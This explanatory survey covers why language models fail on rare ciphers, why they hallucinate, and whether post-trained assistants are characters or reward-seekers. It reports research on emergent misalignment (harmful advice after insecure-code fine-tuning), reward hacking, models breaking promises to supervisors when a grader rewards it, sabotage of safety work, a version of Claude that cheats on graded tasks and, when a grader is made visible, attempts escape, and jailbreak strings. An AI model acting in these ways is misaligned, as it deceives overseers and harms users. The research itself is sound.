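The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how likely the output is as text. In a task with one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the task imperfectly will give some wrong answers a first factor slightly above zero.

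Take a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends with "a bridge of their bjy". In ordinary text "own" is far more likely here than "owl". With made-up numbers:

| Candidate | Probability in ordinary text | Probability of "bjy" if the candidate is right | Product |
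|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| own | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The wrong answer, "own", comes out about 11 times more probable than "owl", although the model rates "bjy" as 90 times more probable for "owl" than for "own". If the model learned the cipher better, so that the probability of "bjy" given "own" fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, "owl" would be 9 times more probable than "own". The same reasoning predicts that better models will make fewer of these mistakes, and that the remaining ones will still favour likely text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates the two factors separately, not that the model does so itself.

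### Ciphers, acronyms, sums and counting

They tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the cipher test, they encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts, then told the models which shift they had used and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. A person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 could presumably also undo a shift of 2, but GPT-4 decoded only 2% of the sentences with that shift.

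Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse order | 32% |

The common calculation in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web is full of examples. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and the two orders appear about equally often in web text. This is evidence against the explanation that reverse order is simply harder than alphabetical order.

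To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues made the news sentences less likely by swapping in unexpected words, then very unlikely by also shuffling the words. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones, and its accuracy at putting a reversed list of words back in order fell from 97% to 53%. The effect was smaller for acronyms, where accuracy was 76% when the answer was a common word and 67% when it was rare.

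They also predicted particular wrong answers. They changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely one, encoded the sentences in rot-13, and checked whether the models would restore the likelier word when decoding them. Both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own", and "otters" to "others" in a sentence about a plan to collaborate with otters. On shift ciphers it had barely learned, it sometimes ignored the input and produced a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

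If a model's failures follow from the task it was trained on, it should count more accurately when the right number is common in text. A more obvious explanation for counting errors is that longer lists are harder to count. In tests on lists of 1 to 100 items, accuracy followed a number's frequency more closely than its size. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. GPT-4 could count 30 letters correctly and then answer 30 again for a list of 29.

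The evidence for the third prediction was mixed, as they had expected. GPT-4 *encoded* likely sentences in rot-13 more accurately than unlikely ones (21% against 11%), but the probability of the input made no significant difference to its accuracy on acronyms or reversed lists. The effect was large for birthdays, where GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the public figures mentioned most on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model can give it reliably only if the date was in its training data.

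### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a test of whether these effects would survive a different kind of training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier experiments on o1. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

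But when a model gets nearly everything right, its accuracy can't show which version of a task is harder for it, so they made two of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted alphabetically much better than in reverse. When the decoded sentence was an unlikely one, o1 handled a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. The probability of the answer also still mattered, and accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length, and o1 tended to reason for longer when the answer was unlikely, which is further evidence that these cases were harder for it.

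More recent tests show that models have become much better at decoding rare shifts. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, gave models single words encoded with all 25 shifts and prompted them to reason step by step. Averaged over the shifts, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right and GPT-4o got 80%. The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, got between 94% and 98%, depending on its reasoning setting. So a shift's rarity is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for short inputs. Unlikely answers may still be harder, but the experiment didn't test this because it used only words that are common in text.

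An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that training on next-word prediction biased GPT-4o towards real words. It had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o decoded the second word correctly but gave the first as "ranker", a real word that also begins with "ra". *CipherBank* (2025) compares the errors of chat models and reasoning models on a wider set of ciphers. Chat models tended to give fluent text that didn't match the input, as the theory predicts. Reasoning models followed the cipher's logic better but made slips in carrying it out, and sometimes overcomplicated simple tasks. Those errors are harder to explain as a result of training on next-word prediction.

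In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a model's built-in preferences directly. (Griffiths also worked on both *Embers* studies.) They gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters give no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would rate all 26 shifts, including zero, as equally likely. All three models had clear preferences. Google's Gemma 3 models favoured a few small shifts, and the larger of the two strongly favoured one, perhaps because Caesar's shift of 3 is the textbook example. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and put more of it on large shifts.

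These results support the idea that models fall back on prior preferences when the input doesn't determine the answer. They also show that this idea has limited use for predicting behaviour, because the three models preferred different shifts even though all were trained to predict text.

### Why language models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use similar reasoning to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

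The first half of their argument is about base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Suppose someone mixes true statements, drawn from the training text, with an equal number of false ones picked at random. A language model can act as the judge if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

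share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The reasoning is fairly short. The judge can make two kinds of mistake:

1. It can accept a false statement. The model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, so it will sometimes generate it.
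2. It can reject a true statement. If the model is well calibrated, the rejected statements as a group have the right total probability. But each rejected true statement has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together they account for at most *V*/*E* of that total. The rest must be on false statements.

Both kinds of mistake therefore lead to false statements when the model generates text. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, but true statements make up half the test, so its error rate is one half. The formula then gives a minimum of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for the share of generated dates that are false. The actual share is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

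How often a base model is in this position depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This fits the finding that GPT-4 knew far fewer birthdays of people who rarely appear on the web.

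A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text poorly. Training pushes models towards good calibration because a model that gives a group of statements too much or too little probability can lower its loss by correcting the error. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task, rather than to missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, such as a birthday that was not in the model's training data.

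### How grading rewards guessing

Developers could in principle train a model to admit ignorance after this first stage. According to the second half of the argument, they haven't fully succeeded because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average (1/365 for a random date), so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero.

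Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. One model guesses and the other abstains:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Under the usual rule, the model that makes 30 false statements scores higher. The last column shows the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which the instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and each error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so a guess that has probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. They want developers to add this rule to the main benchmarks, because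 a separate test for hallucination would have little influence if all the other tests still rewarded guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some false statements in it. The survey shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. To find that out, someone would have to train similar models under different grading rules and compare them.

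Other researchers stress different causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the point about grading but adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so models trained on those ratings can learn to sound confident whatever the benchmarks reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and co-authors that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would make some hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. This dispute seems to be mostly about how to define hallucination. Such a system would still fail to match the truth on most inputs, but it would never state a falsehood, which is what users worry about.

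The account based on grading also assumes that models have some idea when they are guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models do, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Asking a model directly can be less informative. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen counting, word-swapping and cipher questions that it had answered incorrectly, on a scale from 1 to 10, and it gave every question a 1.

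### How much the method can predict

The teleological approach is most useful for deciding what to test. An ordinary cipher benchmark would use ordinary sentences and miss the effect of unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues knew to look for that effect before they ran the experiment, and to test for it they needed only to send the model questions.

A weakness of this view is that some feature of the training task can explain almost any failure afterwards. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in web text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training data may have differed from the web text they examined. GPT-4 was also slightly better at counting emojis than letters, the opposite of what they had predicted, and they leave this unexplained. They say o1's large improvement fits their approach because OpenAI trained it to reason, and its remaining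 sensitivity to probability fits because it had probably also learned to predict text. Both explanations are plausible, but an approach that fits either result gets little support from whichever one occurs.

Many of the same failures also have competing explanations. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions two: that models lack a world model, an internal account of how the thing they describe works, and that they do badly on tasks that are new to them. Several of these explanations would account for a model's difficulty with a rare cipher, so experiments that distinguish between them, such as the counting test and the change from "owl" to "own", are more valuable. Some apparent failures have more mundane causes. When Chen and colleagues used a different prompt, o3-mini's score at its highest reasoning setting fell from 98%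 to 25%, mainly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

Even when the approach correctly predicts which of two tasks is harder, it doesn't predict by how much. In the "owl" and "own" example, the outcome depended on how well the model had learned the cipher, which researchers can find out only by testing the model or examining its mechanisms. So although the reasoning behind the prediction was sound, GPT-4's score of 2% on a shift of 2 was a poor guide to how well models would perform two years later.

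Later training makes such predictions harder. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues considered only next-word prediction, reasoning that it was by far the longest phase of training. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation that developers apply to a system. Human ratings and reinforcement learning create their own pressures, and companies often don't publish the details. Outsiders can test a closed model without seeing its weights, but they can't derive its likely failures unless they know how it was trained.

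## The view that an AI assistant is a character, and the rival view that it seeks reward

A base model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving. Post-training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and researchers disagree about what that later training produces. On one view, the assistant is a character that the language model has learned to play. On the rival view, enough reinforcement learning produces a system that pursues whatever its grader rewards. (The grader is the program or model that scores answers during training, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.)

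The difference between the two views matters most when nobody is grading the assistant. An assistant that plays an honest character should stay honest then, but one that is honest only because graders reward honesty might not.

### Base models as mimics

A model that predicts text well has to take account of who wrote it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Given 143 words from a newer article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the model named Lee as the author, although it could not have seen the article in training. Predicting fiction similarly requires taking account of the characters, because the next line of dialogue depends on what the speaker knows and wants.

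Several writers had already concluded that chatbots are characters. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models can represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have produced a text, and the pseudonymous writer janus described them as simulators of many characters. Murray Shanahan and co-authors described chatbots as role-players in 2023. Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave the idea its current name in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) and did not claim to have originated it.

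In their version, a base model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the language model that generates its lines, much as a reader distinguishes Hamlet from Shakespeare. So it can make sense to call the Assistant honest or resentful without claiming that the network itself has a human-like mind.

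Sometimes a chatbot slips into another role. In February 2024, users told Microsoft's Copilot that they didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or having to worship it. Copilot often answered as a tyrant who threatened them with torture.

### A rule for predicting what training does

Marks and colleagues predict from this that training the Assistant on any response to a prompt should make it more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

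The rule resembles Bayesian inference, with characters as the hypotheses and training examples as the evidence. Suppose a developer trains a model to write code with security holes when users have asked for ordinary code. With invented numbers:

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and ethical | 98% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.05% |
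| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 39% | 68% |

Updating on one example means multiplying each starting probability by the chance beside it, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The malicious character starts out least likely but becomes the most likely after two examples. Such a character would also give harmful advice about medicine or money, so the rule predicts bad behaviour far outside coding. Real training is much more gradual, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it as literal Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong.

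### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and co-authors took a model that already had safety training and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines, suggested making money through theft and violence, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

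The effect can be as large outside the training topic as inside it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, on scales from 0 to 1. Its score also fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions.

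Some evidence also comes from inside the network. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and co-authors found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning the feature up or down made the misaligned behaviour stronger or weaker, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model already represented. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find such features mainly because they are easier to interpret than whatever post-training creates from scratch.

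The most telling test keeps the insecure code and changes only the prompt. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training examples, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Developers call this technique inoculation prompting. If all three characters in the table above would write insecure code 90% of the time when asked, each starting probability would be multiplied by 0.9, and rescaling would restore the original values. Marks and colleagues compare the technique to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

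One could also explain inoculation without characters, by supposing that the model learns to misbehave only when a prompt requests it. But that doesn't explain why a model trained without the request also misbehaves outside coding tasks. The persona account explains both results with one rule.

### Old bird names

Some of the same researchers, Betley, Cocola and colleagues, reported a stranger case in December 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes over just 208 examples. In each example, a user asks for a bird species and the model gives a 19th-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. It gave 38 as the number of US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

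Betley and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. A modern assistant would hardly ever respond only with archaic bird names, so the examples are strong evidence for a 19th-century persona, but they are equally strong evidence for a persona that is old-fashioned only about birds. Suppose the general 19th-century persona has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and the bird-only persona has 1 in 100,000 (again, invented numbers). Both predict the training data equally well, so the general one remains 100 times more probable however many bird names the developer adds.

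The explanation therefore depends on why the general persona starts with an advantage. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's original training text contained many 19th-century speakers but nobody who used archaic language only when naming birds. A bird-only rule may also be more complex for the network. In a similar experiment with malicious medical advice, Turner and co-authors found that a narrowly misaligned solution needed larger weights than a broadly misaligned one to fit the training data equally well. If the general persona is favoured partly because it is simpler, the preference for simple functions that Wilson emphasises would also help determine which character an assistant becomes.

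Betley and colleagues call this an after-the-fact explanation and offer no general theory of which datasets will have such effects. Some of their other results would have been hard to foresee. A model they trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. They trained another on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character from the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the character's murderous goals from that film instead. Every training example showed good behaviour, so a developer who applied the persona rule in the obvious way would probably have missed the danger.

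This also limits inoculation prompting, because a developer must predict the unwanted behaviour before asking for it in the training prompts.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Assistants also do things that no plausible human character would do. Some have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, even though they could solve much harder maths problems. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it's hard to see why such text would make a character more willing to help.

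Marks and colleagues usually attribute such cases to the language model's limitations. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know that this is wrong. On their account, a model can likewise try to portray a competent assistant and fail, and a gibberish string can disrupt the portrayal by exploiting a fault in the network.

This explanation is reasonable for some mistakes but not all. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its written reasoning correctly concluded that it does, but its answer began by calling the equation incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues guess that training had given the model conflicting evidence about the Assistant, some suggesting that it knows arithmetic and some that it usually says no to such questions. But the persona view becomes hard to refute if any odd result can count as a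 faulty performance. It would be easier to test if researchers could identify the fault independently, for example by finding the mechanism that made the model say no.

### How much of an assistant is the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything that matters about an AI assistant. On one extreme view, the language model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is like an alien creature (usually pictured as a "shoggoth" from horror fiction) wearing a mask that it might take off in unfamiliar situations.

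Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so a researcher who studied only the characters' honesty would find nothing wrong.

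One experiment suggests that an assistant's preferences can affect text outside the assistant's turns. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide which task to set. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model gave the preferred outcome a probability of around 50%.

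This is good evidence that post-training changes more than what the model writes for the Assistant. It doesn't show that the network has goals apart from the character, because the character's traits may also affect other text the model writes. Outside chats, these models usually produce text much like a base model's.

Marks and colleagues also explain why they expect the persona view to remain accurate. A base model already has mechanisms for simulating people with all kinds of goals, and they expect training to reuse them, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. They acknowledge that much heavier post-training could weaken this argument. AlphaZero, for instance, learned to pursue a goal without any human characters to imitate.

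### What else shapes emergent misalignment

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets, such as insecure code and risky financial advice, and had other language models rate their answers to general questions. How bad the answers were varied greatly from question to question. If narrow training changed only the Assistant's character, one might expect the answers to be similarly bad on all of them.

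In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more it misbehaved elsewhere. The researchers varied the learning-rate schedule to see whether some models would fit the examples equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no meaningful improvement. This fits the claim that training reaches the broad solution more easily than a narrow one.

Questions that drew more harmful answers from the base model also tended to draw more from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on the two larger question sets. A simple statistical model could predict 20–50% of the variation in later scores from the network's activations on a question before the narrow training. Fine-tuning changed the activations on test questions and training prompts in similar directions, and the changes were more alike where the two kinds of prompt already had more in common.

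One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets is hard to reconcile with the persona rule. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained separate models on the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though a person who gives highly rated chemistry answers doesn't seem especially likely to be malicious. Perhaps the model partly lost its earlier safety training as it learned a new style, a possibility Zhang and colleagues discuss for emergent misalignment in general. A defender of the persona view could reply that forum users are less careful than a professional assistant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona account may be more correlational than mechanistic.

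### Training on good behaviour

If bad examples can make a model worse in general, good ones might make it better. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health and law, with a scoring guide that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model got the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

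The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. In a stricter experiment, the special 5% came only from health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one of these, a set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

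When the researchers reused the conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The gain therefore depended on rewarding good behaviour, not just on exposure to those topics. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused more often on alignment tests (24% against 13%) and in everyday chats (2.7% against 1.5%), but it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

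Training on good behaviour may also protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the scores of the model trained on good behaviour fell by only 0.08 and 0.07 on the two general tests, while the earlier model's had fallen by 0.36 and 0.46. But the earlier model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might give the same protection.

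These results fit the persona view, since an honest doctor is also less likely to cheat at coding. They are also compatible with the rival view, since a model that has learned that graders reward honesty would score better on many tests of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this partly with 16 tests built from real user traffic, which look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these tests was 3.6 points, smaller than the overall gain, although the tests also differ in other ways. The researchers don't rule out that the model behaved better partly because it recognised some tests.

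### The case for reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and can't directly score the reasons for it. Suppose one model is honest because it follows its developers' intentions, and another is honest because it expects graders to reward honesty. Whenever graders reward honesty, the two models behave identically, so training doesn't favour the first. When a grader makes mistakes, the model that does whatever the grader rewards gets the higher score. This strategy is also useful in almost any graded task, so more reinforcement learning creates more opportunities for it to emerge and be strengthened.

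*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. A user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

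They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might develop related motivations that are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself and carry different risks.

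### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the same o3 training run using invented articles and textbooks that presented certain claims about graders as fact. Asking a model about its motives would provide little evidence of them. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards would not help much either, because the model may treat the statement as a test.

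For each checkpoint they made two copies. One copy learned from the documents that graders reward finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only with a forbidden tool, after the model had explicitly promised a supervisor not to use it. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

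| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is what *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, calls the grader gap. For a behaviour *f*,

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other authority opposes it − rate of *f* when the grader opposes *f* and the other authority wants it

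The conflict between graders' and users' preferences matters because, if the documents included only the graders' preference for some behaviour, the model might infer that users like it too, or produce it simply because the documents mentioned it so often.

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% would miss this and conclude that the late checkpoint was more honest.

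The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, so the model didn't simply become more responsive to authority.

They also tried the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Another group had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and its average grader gap on one coding choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted much less, which matched that group's impression that it had learned the habit only weakly.

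These results are strong, but they come from one training run. The rise varied between coding tests. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning. OpenAI left safety training out of this run, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

### Why a trait spreads during training

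A trait can become more common in reinforcement learning even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes under selection. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's share = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more than average. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.53, and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.027. If each answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the trait's share rises by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15%. After a second round, it would be 22%.

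The formula gives the same result whether mentioning the grader causes the higher reward or only tends to accompany good answers, which is why Soubki and colleagues call the process hitchhiking. Their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models trained with a standard reinforcement learning method.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several organisations, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it in experiments on a range of models and training set-ups.

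*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and a simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a trick that works only on that task or by working out what the grader wants. The trick starts out a million times as common, and each round of training multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds in that round by 1.1. After 200 rounds on one task, both strategies have grown equally, so the trick is still a million times as common. If the 200 rounds are instead spread evenly over 20 tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets only ten rounds and grows by a factor of 2.6. Working out what the grader wants succeeds in all 200 rounds and grows by a factor of about 190 million, which makes it about 73 times as common as any one trick.

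In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can come to dominate if training is diverse enough. The calculation above assumes that reasoning about the grader increases reward in every environment. It also assumes that the model reasons this way at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce something the model never tries.

### Telling the two views apart

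Most ordinary tests can't distinguish an honest character from a system that has learned that honesty scores well. The two views make different predictions about a few experiments:

| Experiment | If the assistant is a character | If it seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change only what the model believes graders reward | It behaves much as before | It follows the grader |
| Remove every sign of a grader | It behaves much as before | Its good behaviour may lapse |
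| Reward cheating on graded tasks | It also becomes worse in ordinary conversation | It misbehaves mainly where it expects a grade |

In the first experiment, the late o3 checkpoint behaved like a reward-seeker. Evidence from the third is mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and co-authors found in 2025 that when models learned to exploit flawed scoring, they began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including by trying to sabotage safety work. This looks like emergent misalignment, and an approach similar to inoculation prompting reduced it.

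A later experiment at Anthropic had a different result. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a version of Claude that, according to Astral Codex Ten, they trained on the worst flawed tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and wouldn't try to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things when they added a prompt saying it would be graded and made a grader visible.

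That pattern is close to what the reward-seeking view predicts, although the model still behaved well when there was no grader. Astral Codex Ten suggests an explanation that also fits the persona view, in which the model treats cheating on a graded task as part of the assignment, just as it would treat writing insecure code for a security student. The blogger nostalgebraist thinks that reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but elaborate plans to get a high score don't, because they wouldn't achieve anything there.

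The two views can also be combined. Post-training might select a character who cares a lot about grades, such as an ambitious student, and that character would follow the grader in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would need to look inside the network to distinguish this from reward-seeking that training built from scratch. The persona account would gain support if features that respond to grade-obsessed people in ordinary text also drive the model's behaviour towards its grader, and lose support if that behaviour depends on features that first appeared in post-training.

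A more direct experiment would combine the two research programmes. Researchers could take two copies of OpenAI's model with beneficial training and use invented documents to convince one that graders reward honesty and the other that they reward deception. If both copies stayed honest, the training would have produced something like an honest character. A large gap in honesty between them would mean that much of the improvement depended on the model's beliefs about its grader.

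## Does the preference for simple functions come from the architecture, the optimiser or the data?

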